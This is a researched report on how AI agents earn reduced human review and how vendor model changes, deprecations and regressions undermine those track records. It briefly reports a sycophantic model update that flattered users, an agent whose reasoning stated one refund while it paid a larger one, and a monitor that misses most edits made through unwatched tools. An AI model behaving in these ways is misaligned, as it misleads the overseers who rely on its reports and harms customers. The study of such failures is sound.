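# Whether AI agents can keep earned autonomy when their models change every few months

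## What earned autonomy is and why a model change threatens it

Earned autonomy is permission for an AI agent to act with less human review. An organisation grants it because the agent has a record of reliable work, and withdraws it if the record worsens. For example, an online retailer might use an agent to check complaints against its refund policy and issue refunds. At first the agent only drafts refunds, and staff approve or correct each one. After some months of reliable work, the retailer lets it pay refunds below a set amount without prior review. Then the supplier of the underlying AI model releases a new one, and the retailer switches to it. The agent keeps its name, login, instructions and permission to pay, but it earned that permission with the old model. At the time of the switch, nobody has any record of how the new model handles this retailer's refunds.

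The new model may well be better at the job, but the retailer does not know yet. Because vendors replace their models every few months, the retailer will soon face the same uncertainty again.

### The parts of an agent

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The model is the trained network inside the agent, which reads the case and produces the next step. Everything else is the harness: the prompts that instruct the model, the tools it can call, its stored memory, its permissions and the code that connects them. A model vendor trains and serves the model, while the deployer (here the retailer) puts the agent into operation.

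Anthropic concludes in an engineering post that evaluating an agent means evaluating its harness and model together. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests of AI reasoning, shows how much the pairing can matter. It ran one OpenAI model through the same unfamiliar puzzle environments with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning state between requests and condensed long conversations. Solving puzzles is very different from handling refunds, and this test changed the harness and kept the model, the reverse of the retailer's case. Still, both scores depended on the model and harness together, and by the same reasoning so did the refund agent's clean months.

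A track record is the logged results of an agent's past work. For the refund agent, it would list each refund the agent proposed, what the reviewer did with it, and whether anyone later had to reverse it. *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026), from the market-research firm IDC, gives the example of an agent that handled 1,240 invoice exceptions in 90 days. Staff modified 15 of them, so the agent and its reviewers agreed in 98.8% of cases. IDC says these figures must come from the deployer's own operations and data, not from vendor benchmarks. An autonomy level is a defined step on the way from reading and reporting to acting alone, and an agent moves from one step to the next based on its track record.

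### The Agentic Trust Framework

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, turns this idea into a written procedure. It starts from "zero trust", the security principle that no user or system deserves trust by default and that checking never stops. Its four levels are named after job titles. An Intern reads data and reports on it, but cannot create, change or delete records. A Junior recommends actions, and a person must approve each one. A Senior carries out approved types of action within limits and notifies people afterwards. A Principal works alone within its domain and passes only unusual cases to a person. The framework lists automated refunds within limits among the uses for a Senior, so the retailer's agent belongs at that level.

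An agent has to pass five gates at every promotion. The performance gate contains most of the numbers:

| Promotion to | Minimum time at the level below | Accuracy | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 2 weeks | no threshold | above 99% |
| Senior | 4 weeks | above 95% | above 99.5% |
| Principal | 8 weeks | above 99% | above 99.9% |

The security gate always requires a vulnerability assessment and a configuration audit, adding penetration testing (a simulated attack on the system) for Seniors and adversarial testing for Principals. To pass the business-value gate, the deployer must define success metrics, establish a baseline and get the stakeholders' agreement, and from Senior upwards must also calculate the return on investment. The incident gate requires a history free of critical incidents at the current level. From Senior upwards, someone must also have traced the root causes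 and verified the fixes. The last gate is governance sign-off by the technical owner and the business owner, joined by the security team for Seniors and a risk committee for Principals.

A refund agent therefore needs at least six weeks before it can pay anyone on its own, and at least fourteen to become a Principal. The gates set no minimum number of cases, which seems a weakness, because accuracy above 95% over four weeks is much stronger evidence if the agent recommended five thousand refunds than if it recommended forty. IDC's conditions are better on this point because they require a statistically significant volume of real transactions. Under the framework, agents lose autonomy faster than they gain it, and any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal. The compliance-software company RuleMesh reports, in *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does*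 (2026), that a change of model resets the trust evaluation entirely.

The Alliance supports the scheme with one case, an unnamed healthcare IT team that adopted it after a near miss with an over-privileged automation. The team kept its agent read-only for two weeks, then let it propose fixes for human approval. Staff eventually approved more than 95% of the proposals without changes. The account ends at Junior level, where a person still approves every action. It shows that a team can build a record this way, but not whether the record predicts what the agent will do without prior approval. The Alliance has also included the four levels in its broader governance framework for agents, set out in *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026).

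### The AWS score and tiers

Amazon's cloud division published a design in August 2026 that replaces the calendar with a running score. AWS, in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, computes a number from 0 to 100 over a rolling window of the agent's last 50 actions:

score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

Accuracy measures whether the agent completes tasks correctly. Safety measures whether it stays within its boundaries and uses only permitted tools, and consistency measures how little its pattern of tool use drifts. Compliance measures whether it reasons before acting and follows guardrails, and efficiency measures whether it avoids needless retries. A weighted average of these scores can hide a low one. An agent that scores 60 on safety and 95 on everything else still gets 88 overall. AWS therefore also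 sets a minimum safety score, which high scores elsewhere cannot offset. Operators' decisions limit the safety score too. If they reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, its safety score cannot exceed 70.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | 0–40 | Read and list, with two tools visible |
| T2, Supervised | 41–70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
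| T3, Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with human review of anomalies |
| T4, Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with an audit afterwards |

Every new agent starts at T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must keep its score above the promotion threshold for the whole window. That threshold is five points above the bottom of the next tier, so an agent in T2 has to hold 76 to enter T3 but loses T3 only at 71. This gap, which engineers call hysteresis, keeps an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers. The system demotes an agent immediately when safety drops below its floor, or when it detects a prompt injection, meaning text that hides instructions in what the agent reads. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tier, so enforcement does not depend on how the model behaves. A delivery gate also tests changed versions of the agent before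 release.

AWS calls this slow promotion, but a busy refund agent might complete fifty actions in a morning. Fifty is also a small sample. An agent that gets fifty refunds in a row right could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Other designs set the level for each skill instead of for the whole agent. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, track the correction rate, the share of an agent's outputs that a person had to correct in a given window. An agent moves up on a skill only if the rate is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the deployer has a validated quality scorer, enough of the outputs must pass that too, and a named person's authorisation must be recorded. The system demotes the skill automatically when the correction rate rises too far. Weber and Taneja also point out that a low correction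 rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, which is a problem for any record built on human review.

### What the record assumes

All of these schemes infer future behaviour from past behaviour. In IDC's invoice example, staff changed 15 of 1,240 decisions. By ordinary statistics, the agent's underlying correction rate is probably between about 0.7% and 2%, and a manager could reasonably plan on a similar rate next quarter. This assumes that the 1,240 cases and next quarter's cases all come from the same process. The invoices must stay roughly alike, the reviewers must apply the same standard, and the same system must make the decisions. A model update immediately breaks the last condition. The dashboard still shows that staff left 98.8% of decisions unchanged, but that figure was measured on the old system.

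AWS argues against fixed permissions partly because an agent can be accurate on Monday and wrong on Tuesday after a prompt change or a model update. Yet its tier rules have no provision for a new model. New agents start at T1, but the rules leave open whether an existing agent with a new model counts as new. If it doesn't, the new model inherits the old one's tier and permissions. The short window helps, because after fifty actions the score reflects only the new model. But to gather that evidence, the retailer has to let an unproven model pay out money.

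Users who follow no formal scheme seem to carry their trust across updates without much thought. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. Some of that rise may only reflect people changing a default setting that asks for manual approval. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of the agent's uninterrupted stretches of work also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the growth was smooth across model releases. We would expect dips if users had pulled back sharply after each release. This is weak evidence, since it covers only the longest stretches and the user base was growing fast, but it fits the suspicion that people trust the product they know by name, whichever model it runs on.

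The Cloud Security Alliance chose its job titles to encourage people to think of agents as "digital employees". *Earned, Not Configured*, by the blogger shyanming, also compares agents with new hires, who get a probation period, small assignments and gradually wider scope, and asks why agents get a configuration file instead. The procedure carries over to agents well enough, but an employee who passes probation in March is still the same person in September. She may have picked up bad habits, but such changes are mostly gradual, and she keeps the skills her manager observed. After a model update, a retailer's refund agent is closer to a new hire who has taken over a predecessor's badge, login and personnel file. The likeness is not exact, because the harness stays in place and the two models may resemble each other closely. But the retailer measured, in shyanming's words, "the harness with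 that model in it".

A good record also does less for an agent than for a person. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, observes that organisations can give trusted insiders wide discretion because they are restrained by more than access rights, including professional obligations, supervision and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation. Agents do not respond to such pressures in the way people do. An agent's record is therefore only evidence, without the added restraint that an employee feels because she has a clean record to lose. Once that evidence stops applying, the agent's record gives no other reason for confidence. Shajari concludes that an agent's authority should not be presumed to survive a change that bears on it merely because the agent's identity is the same.

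When the retailer switches models, it has broadly three options. It can do a full reset, returning the agent to the lowest level to earn its permissions again with the new model. It can use delta requalification, testing only what the update may have changed and keeping the rest of the evidence. Or it can base the agent's authority mainly on limits outside the model, which apply whichever model is running. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for running agents inside companies, includes one such limit, under which refunds above a threshold stay gated however much trust the agent has earned elsewhere.

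## How long an agent can hold its autonomy between model changes

How often the retailer has to choose between these options depends on why its model changes. The retailer can keep its current model when a vendor releases a new one, but it has to switch once the vendor retires the old one. Vendors also sometimes revise what runs under an existing model name, and the retailer may never notice.

### How often models change

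New releases arrive every few weeks. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it aims at agents and coding, on 19 May 2026. It followed with 3.6 Flash on 21 July, 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September, so the last two gaps were 23 and 20 days. The earliest retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* appear to fall one year after each release. If so, the last six Opus models came out six to ten weeks apart. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, found that the lead on its capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

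The retailer can let most of these pass. Checking complaints against a refund policy probably doesn't require the highest-scoring model on the market.

Forced changes are much rarer. In April 2025 Ted Sanders of OpenAI said that the company generally did not want to make developers swap models every few months. The software developer Willison (2025) republished his comment. The dates since then are mostly consistent with what Sanders said. The table below uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's retirement pages and Google's release notes and *Gemini deprecations*. Each model's life starts at its listed release or the date in its name.

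| Model | Start | Vendor's notice | End of service | Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 21 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Jun 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 18 Feb 2026 | 1 Jun 2026 | 16 months |
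| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | none in the release notes | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 weeks |

A retailer that had picked any of the first five could have gone a year or more without a forced change. Vendors usually allow this much time, but they don't guarantee it. Google replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash after 20 weeks, on the day it released 3.7 Flash, although its deprecations page in June had listed no shutdown date for 3.5 Flash.

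Since 8 October, Google has routed requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, and requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash, instead of turning the old models off. A refund agent with an old model name in its settings would have kept issuing refunds that day, with a different model making the decisions and no error message to alert anyone.

Other vendors mostly let requests to the old model name fail. Requests to a retired Claude model return an error, and OpenAI's retired models stop accepting requests through the standard interface. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June 2026, the workflow-automation company Make warned customers, in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, that any workflow still using them would fail. Failure is safer for earned autonomy because the agent stops before an untested model can use its permissions, though it is a nuisance and may be expensive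 for a shop with a queue of refunds.

Some model names are aliases that the vendor can switch to a different model. For example, "gemini-flash-latest" points to whichever model Google currently chooses. Google pointed it at Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. IntuitionLabs' *Changing AI Models in Validated Workflows* (2026), a guide for the drug industry, reports that Google gives at least two weeks' email notice before such a switch. The guide warns that an organisation using a floating alias has in effect given its vendor control over changes. Vendors can also change settings around a model without renaming it. OpenAI's *Model release notes*, for example, say the company expects to keep adjusting how long models in ChatGPT think before they answer.

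### How much warning deployers get

OpenAI promises the longest notice of the three vendors, with at least six months for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, such as those for coding. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI advises against using them for critical work unless the customer can move quickly. It also reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, although neither looks like a specialised variant or a preview.

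Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Two notices in the first half of 2025 ran for about six months, but its five from December 2025 to September 2026 ran for only 60 to 62 days. The company says it retires models because it needs the capacity to serve new ones.

Google promises "advance notice" of the exact shutdown date on its deprecations page but sets no minimum notice period. The page lists the earliest date each model might be shut down, and that date can move. In June 2026 it listed 16 October for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. In September Google restricted the 2.5 models to existing users and said it would keep serving them until further notice. On 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google scheduled their requests to be routed automatically to newer models from 1 December. This gave existing users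 of a model that had run for 17 months 29 days to prepare, compared with the 11 days Google had given for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

Google may offer firmer terms in its service for businesses. Google Cloud's *Model versions* says that a stable model there typically has a retirement date from the start, and that new access closes a month before that date. According to IntuitionLabs, Google Cloud also commits not to bring a published date forward. Google Cloud says requests to a retired model typically return an error, which at least alerts the customer to the retirement. On Microsoft's cloud, IntuitionLabs reports, standard deployments upgrade automatically at retirement unless the customer opts out, while deployments on reserved capacity never upgrade automatically.

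These terms apply to deployers who connect their own software to a model through an API. A retailer that works inside a finished product usually gets less time. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o and several other models would be removed from ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change to the API. GPT-5.1 was removed from ChatGPT in March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It had been available there for four months, but it will have been in the API for more than sixteen when it shuts down there in April 2027. In August 2025, users got no warning. Willison (2025) described how older models disappeared from a consumer account as soon as GPT-5 arrived, before complaints led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back for paying users.

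Agent vendors, which build on other companies' models, also set their own dates for retiring them. GitHub announced on 7 May, five months before OpenAI gave notice on GPT-4.1 itself, that its coding assistant Copilot would drop the model (*Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1*, 2026). The cloud host DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice by email, though it may adjust this for models from vendors such as OpenAI and Anthropic to match their schedules. So the retailer needs to know the notice period of whoever supplies its agent, which may be much shorter than the model vendor's. Contracts can sometimes improve on these terms.

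### What version pinning freezes

The usual defence is version pinning, or fixing an agent to one dated model version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, so that its model changes only when someone decides to change it. Pinning freezes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. IntuitionLabs quotes Anthropic's assurance that the model behind such an identifier stays the same for as long as the identifier exists.

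It also quotes Anthropic's warning that changes to the computing infrastructure can cause minor differences in behaviour even when the weights are the same. For a refund agent with thousands of logged cases, these small differences are tolerable because the record still describes essentially the same system. Ordinary monitoring should catch a large difference.

The parts around the model can change more abruptly. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's API rejects three settings that control the randomness in a model's choice of words, including "temperature". Earlier API versions still accept them for older models, but return an error for Claude 4.7 and later if the customer changes the defaults. A retailer that had lowered the temperature to make its agent's replies more uniform would need to pin the API version as well as the model, and would still lose the setting when it upgraded to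 Claude 4.7 or later.

Deployers who rent part of the harness from a vendor also need to track changes to that harness, which pinning the model does not prevent. In September 2026 Google released a new version of its ready-made Antigravity agent that renamed the built-in file tools and switched from rewriting whole files to replacing individual lines. Google shut down the old version 18 days later. OpenAI plans to close its Agent Builder on 30 November 2026, along with a service that stores customers' reusable prompts.

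A pinned model also works only until its provider retires it. Training a custom version does not extend that time at OpenAI, which shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their base models. Some customers may be able to keep a model past its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, but OpenAI directs them to its sales team and publishes no terms. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to offer them again one day, but a retailer whose agent depends on one can't use it in the meantime.

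### The share of time at full autonomy

Suppose an agent loses its autonomy at every model change and works under closer review until it has earned it back. If U is the number of weeks between changes and R is the number of weeks it takes to requalify, then:

share of time at full autonomy = (U − R) / U, or zero when R exceeds U

Under the Agentic Trust Framework's minimum times, R is 14 weeks for a Principal and 6 weeks for a Senior, the level at which the refund agent may pay customers. The last column below assumes a faster procedure that takes two weeks.

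| Time between changes | Principal, R = 14 | Senior, R = 6 | Faster procedure, R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 73% | 88% | 96% |
| 26 weeks | 46% | 77% | 92% |
| 13 weeks | 0% | 54% | 85% |
| 7 weeks | 0% | 14% | 71% |

If its model changed every quarter, an agent under the framework would never become a Principal, but it would pay refunds as a Senior for seven weeks of each quarter before going back to the start. If the retailer always switched to the leading model on Epoch's index, which changes at a median pace of once every seven weeks, its agent would be free to pay refunds for only one week between changes. Staff would have to check its work for the other six, so a promotion scheme probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

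Real figures would be lower, because the framework's times are minimums. A penetration test or a risk committee that meets once a month could easily add several weeks. A small shop may not process enough refunds in six weeks to learn much about a new model.

### Letting the old version work while the new one qualifies

The formula assumes that the old version stops on the day the new one starts its trial. Usually it need not. The retailer can leave the old model in charge of refunds, with its autonomy intact, while the new one drafts decisions on the same complaints for staff to check. Once the new version has qualified, it takes over. Autonomy then lapses only if the old version disappears first. With V as the overlap, the number of weeks in which the old version still works while the new one is on trial:

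lapse = R − V, or zero when V is at least R

share of time at full autonomy = (U − lapse) / U

The next table applies this to an agent that needs 14 weeks and changes model once a year. It assumes the retailer does nothing until the vendor's notice arrives.

| Overlap | Lapse | Share of time at full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 weeks | 73% |
| 29 days, as for Gemini 2.5 | 9.9 weeks | 81% |
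| 60 days, Anthropic's minimum | 5.4 weeks | 90% |
| 3 months, as for GPT-4.1 | 1 week | 98% |
| 6 months, OpenAI's standard minimum | none | 100% |

An agent that changed models every quarter, always with 14 weeks of overlap, would also keep its autonomy 100% of the time, while one that changed once a year with no overlap would have it 73% of the time. Overlap therefore matters more than the pace of releases. The refund agent needs only six weeks to become a Senior, so even Anthropic's 60 days are enough overlap for it.

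Overlap can begin as soon as a suitable successor exists, so a retailer that starts before the retirement notice arrives gets a longer overlap. It can lose that extra time by waiting for the vendor's recommended replacement. Anthropic now recommends Sonnet 5.5 to users of Sonnet 4.5, but the new model seems to have come out only two days before the notice, which leaves about nine weeks to test it. A retailer that had started on an earlier successor in the summer would have had longer, but it would have moved to a model that was no longer the newest.

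A model must also remain available long enough after its trial to make the trial worthwhile. Gemini 3.7 Flash was available for only eight weeks, so it would not have completed a 14-week procedure. Gemini 3.5 Flash would have had six weeks of full autonomy. A model that lasts a year would have 38 weeks if its trial began on the day of its release, and the retailer would be testing the next model during the last 14 of them. The agent would never lose its autonomy under this schedule, but the retailer would be testing a successor more than a third of the time.

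During that work, the retailer pays for two models, and staff must review the new one's drafts even though the old one no longer needs much review. The new version can easily complete the framework's first six weeks while the old one keeps working. But the eight weeks as a Senior require it to act on its own, so the retailer would have to give it some real refunds to pay and leave the rest to the old version.

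### Staying on an old version

Each time the retailer skips a release, it avoids a round of requalification and can keep adding to its record on the current model. OpenAI's API has offered one version of GPT-4o since August 2024 and will drop it in January 2027. A deployer that pinned that version at the start could have 29 months of evidence about a single model by then, and a good idea of which cases it gets wrong.

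An agent that stays on an older model often misses out on better performance and sometimes on a lower price. Google priced Gemini 3.6 Flash below 3.5 Flash, for example. Better scores on coding or science may add little for an agent that already handles refunds well, but security is a stronger reason to move. In June 2026 Google launched a tool that lets Gemini 3.5 Flash operate a computer, with protection against prompt injection. A refund agent reads messages from strangers, and some of them want refunds they are not owed. If a newer model is better at resisting prompt injection, the old model's clean record is less reassuring than it looks, because it may only mean that few people have tried to trick it.

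Support also declines with age. Anthropic no longer updates its "legacy" models. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warned that deprecated models, which are awaiting retirement, were "likely to be less reliable than active models". An agent can therefore start to fail more often in its last months, when the retailer relies on it while the successor qualifies.

Eventually the retailer has to make a larger jump. OpenAI recommends that users of o3, a model from April 2025, move to GPT-6.1 Sol, and that users of GPT-4o move to GPT-6 Luna. Both moves skip the whole GPT-5 series. A large jump may require new prompts and settings as well as a new model, so R probably grows with the number of versions skipped. If the jump takes 20 weeks instead of the six a smaller one would have taken, a 60-day notice period no longer covers it.

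For the refund agent, one planned change a year looks better than following every release or waiting for the retirement email. The retailer would pin a dated version and regularly check its retirement date, which OpenAI provides in a field that software can read. The retailer would start testing a successor at least R weeks before the earliest date the vendor might withdraw the old model, plus some extra weeks in case the first candidate fails. If a service sets no minimum notice and reroutes requests automatically, the retailer cannot count on having that time. It would do better to buy the same model on firmer terms, or to keep the agent's permissions low enough that an unannounced replacement could do little harm.

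## How much an agent's behaviour changes when its model is replaced

How long the successor's trial must last, and how much of the old record the retailer can keep, depends on how differently the two models behave. In recent studies, most results stay the same after an update, but a noticeable minority get worse even when the average score rises. Most of this evidence comes from models answering single questions, but the few studies of agents suggest that tool use can change considerably between versions.

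### Why a better average can hide regressions

A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call this a negative flip and define its rate over the cases the old model got right:

negative flip rate = P(new model wrong | old model right)

Average scores don't show this rate because they reflect only the difference between fixes and regressions. Suppose the old model decides 950 of 1,000 complaints correctly and the new one decides 960 correctly. The new model scores 96% whether it fixed ten errors and broke nothing, or fixed all 50 old errors and made 40 new ones on complaints the old model had decided correctly.

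New errors can do more harm than old ones because people have learned to watch for the old ones. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal and colleagues, 2019), people made decisions with a model's advice and learned when to overrule it. An update that made the model more accurate could still worsen their joint performance if it introduced errors in cases where people had come to trust the advice. At the retailer, staff who know that the agent misreads bundle offers will check those refunds and approve the others without checking.

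Regressions matter most for agents with excellent records. An agent that is right in 99% of cases, the Agentic Trust Framework's threshold for a Principal, has errors in only 1% of cases left to fix. If a new model breaks 2% of the cases that the old one got right, the agent's accuracy falls to about 98%, even if the new model fixes every old error.

### Early evidence

The best-known early study is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first draft, one task asked whether a number was prime, but the test used only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that this could not distinguish a loss of skill from a new habit of answering "not prime". They also pointed out that the coding test failed some answers only because the newer model had wrapped its code in formatting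 marks. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime. Cacioli (2026) notes in *Beyond the Mean* that GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve.

The criticism matters less to a deployer than to someone asking whether GPT-4 became less capable, because the deployer's software may fail on unexpected formatting marks even when the code inside them is good.

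A model can also give different answers to the same question. According to Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Chen and colleagues found that a single version gave inconsistent answers in 2.8% of cases on one measurement and 7.0% on another. This means some apparent regressions are noise, so the better recent studies run each case many times.

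In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that results from its offline tests and a trial with users had looked good, but that its launch checks had not included a test for sycophancy. A refund agent with the same fault might pay refunds that the policy excludes to please customers.

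### The same questions, asked of successive models

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 public test questions 50 times per model, changing only the model name. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. When they shuffled the model labels 1,000 times to see what chance alone would produce, this rule flagged no changes.

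| Update | Test | Change in average (points) | Reliably worse | Reliably better | Practically unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 5.0% | 8.2% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 6.0% | 17.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 8.3% | 11.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 4.4% | 7.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 15.0% | 9.0% | 67.0% |
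| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 13.3% | 6.7% | 57.0% |

Results on the remaining questions were inconclusive. The update to GPT-5.5 raised all three averages but made performance reliably worse on 5% to 8% of the questions, which a deployer who looked only at the averages would have missed.

These percentages are probably higher than they would be for a refund agent handling routine complaints. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models could still improve or decline, and rejected several popular ones because too few questions produced mixed results. The study also covers only one vendor's models, and they used no tools. No model refused more than five times in 15,000 responses.

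Much of the apparent decline in following instructions came from formatting. Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 when the scorer required the exact format, but only 0.04 points below when it ignored small differences. The retailer needs the strict score if its payment software expects the amount in a fixed format, but the loose score is more relevant if staff read the output.

Skipping a version does not necessarily cause more regressions than upgrading to the next one. In mathematics, results got worse on 6% of questions between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and on 15% between GPT-5.5 and Sol, but on only 5% when moving directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol. Some of the questions on which Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 were ones that GPT-5.5 had answered better than GPT-5.4.

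Cacioli found a similar mixture of gains and losses in two small open models, asking each version 2,000 questions ten times. From Llama 3 to 3.1, the average score rose by 1.6 points, but the new version did reliably worse on 10.3% of questions and reliably better on 11.0%. From Qwen 2.5 to 3, the average rose by 2.8 points, with 12.7% of questions reliably worse and 15.3% reliably better, although chance could explain the number of losses in Qwen. Performance on most questions did not reliably change in either pair. The new Llama got worse at physics and the new Qwen at law, so a deployer cannot assume that the next update will cause failures on the same kind of case as the last one.

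Deployers would benefit from knowing in advance which cases will flip. Sheng and Lu studied five updates of small open models, looking for warning signs such as low confidence or a large shift in the probabilities behind an answer. The old model's low confidence was a fairly good sign in multiple-choice questions, but in one set of programming problems it was often little better than chance. The old models had solved 43 to 125 of those problems, and the updates broke 10 to 17 of the ones they had solved. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest tenth of cases back to the old model, but this clearly helped in only one of the three examples they describe. Many of their signals require access to the model's internals, which commercial vendors don't provide.

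The harness also affects the number of regressions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares models that judge how well documents match a search. With one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1, but got wrong 5.7% of the cases the older model got right. A different prompt caused much higher regression rates in nearly all the model families. A retailer therefore can't assume another company's regression rate will apply to its own agent, even for the same two models.

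### What changes when the model acts

Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports the test closest to the retailer's situation. Toloka, a company that evaluates AI models, gave agents 711 tasks from six business areas, including airlines and travel bookings. The agents had to read records, apply a written policy and update a database, and succeeded only if the final database matched an expert's version exactly. Every model attempted each task five times.

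GPT-5.5 succeeded about 66% of the time. At matching reasoning settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.7 to 4.0 points lower and GPT-5.6 Terra 6.7 to 8.7 points lower. Across the four comparisons, 123 of 2,844 pairs of results (about 4%) fell from at least four successes in five to at most one, and 30 (about 1%) went the other way.

Tool use changed in both good and bad ways. The table gives the share of runs that showed each behaviour, counting only runs in which it could have occurred:

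| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 models |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call returned an error | 21% | 7–10% |
| The agent checked the record after its final change | 3% | 7–10% |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 19% | 24–30% |
| The agent read more data and then made further changes | 25% | 34–39% |
| The agent left extra records behind | 7% | 10–12% |

Nearly all the drop in tool errors came from the airline tasks. The increases in repeated calls and extra records were more widespread. In one travel case, the agent correctly calculated a refund of $662, which excluded a non-refundable $35 fee, but then paid $697. A reviewer who read only the agent's reasoning would have approved the refund.

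The regressions were mainly on tasks within the models' abilities. Sol at the medium setting showed almost no change on the hardest fifth of tasks. Its largest losses were on tasks that other models usually completed, which are the tasks a deployer would be most likely to hand over to an agent.

Toloka gathered the GPT-5.5 results in April and May and the GPT-5.6 results in July, so changes in how OpenAI ran the models could have caused some of the difference. Toloka also has a commercial interest in showing that companies need private tests. At launch, OpenAI claimed state-of-the-art results for Sol in coding, knowledge work, cybersecurity and science, and by Toloka's count Sol beats GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent tests. Sol could well be better at working through difficult tasks but worse at stopping when it has finished a simple one.

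Other studies find large differences in how models do the same work. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 looked up records of earlier work an average of 0.14 times per task, compared with 6.41 times for GPT-5.5, though both made 13 to 14 calls per task to the live environment. If a refund agent's behaviour changed as much, it might go from ignoring a customer's earlier claims to checking them every time, or the reverse.

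Changing vendors can also undermine monitoring. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that, in one harness, Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with the built-in editing tool. GPT-5.5 made 0.5% of its edits that way and 69% with Python scripts. A monitor that checked only the editing tool would have missed almost all of GPT-5.5's edits.

Some habits may survive the update because the harness passes them on. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), when a larger Qwen model took over the session history of a smaller one, it mentioned budgets and checking less often, almost as rarely as the smaller model did. The study does not establish that these inherited habits caused the changes in performance. Still, the retailer should test the new model with the memory it will inherit, because a trial with empty memory could give a different result.

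### Updates that mostly help

GPT-5.6 was an exception on Toloka's tasks. The company examined eleven other updates within model families, from seven vendors, and all of them raised the average score. The update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added about three points. OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) claims a larger gain on a test of work with office documents, where GPT-5.5 made 46% fewer errors than GPT-5.4. That source is a vendor's customer story, and it does not include how many previously correct answers became wrong.

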